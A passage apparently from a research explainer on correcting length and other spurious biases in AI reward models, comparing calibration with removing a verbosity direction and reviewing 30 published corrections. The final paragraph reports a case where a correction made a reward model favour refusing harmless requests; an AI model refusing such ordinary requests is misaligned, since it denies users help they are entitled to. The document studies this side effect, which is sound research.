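| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, though three of them had favoured longer ones before. One would expect this from a correction that mixes differences between prompts with differences within them. In the earlier example, length made no difference within either of the two prompts, but subtracting the overall slope would make every longer answer score 0.7 points lower than the shorter answer to the same prompt. Estimating the correction within prompts avoids this problem.

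Removing the verbosity direction brought the within-prompt correlation with length closer to zero in all five models and improved the choices of four. It made the AllenAI model's choices worse, even though that model's correlation had almost disappeared. On maths problems, the calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%, while removing the direction left it almost unchanged.

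The comparison is not quite independent, since Lamparth, Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer worked on both the retest and one of the two methods. The retest also used the calibration at its standard strength, without tuning it for each reward model. Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, so these results are better evidence that a pooled correlation can mislead than that either method is better.

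### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or preference training. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, counting the reviewers' own retests. Another twelve showed an improvement in trained policies or selected answers but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on true reward in trained policies or selected answers. None of the 30 provided enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation, and none measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

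The corrections may still have worked. The standard is very strict, because almost any correction will slightly change some feature that correlates with its target. Lamparth and colleagues allow for this by ignoring changes within the margin of error, but that margin shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough data nearly every success would count as contaminated. It would make more sense to decide in advance how large a change in confidence or sycophancy would matter.

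Some side effects are so large that the threshold hardly matters. In one surveyed work from 2026, researchers gave less weight to training comparisons that seemed to teach a reward model stylistic biases. Accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 points. The researchers traced this to comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. With less weight on those, the reward model had begun to favour refusing harmless requests. The problem showed up on an ordinary benchmark because the benchmark happened to include the affected questions.
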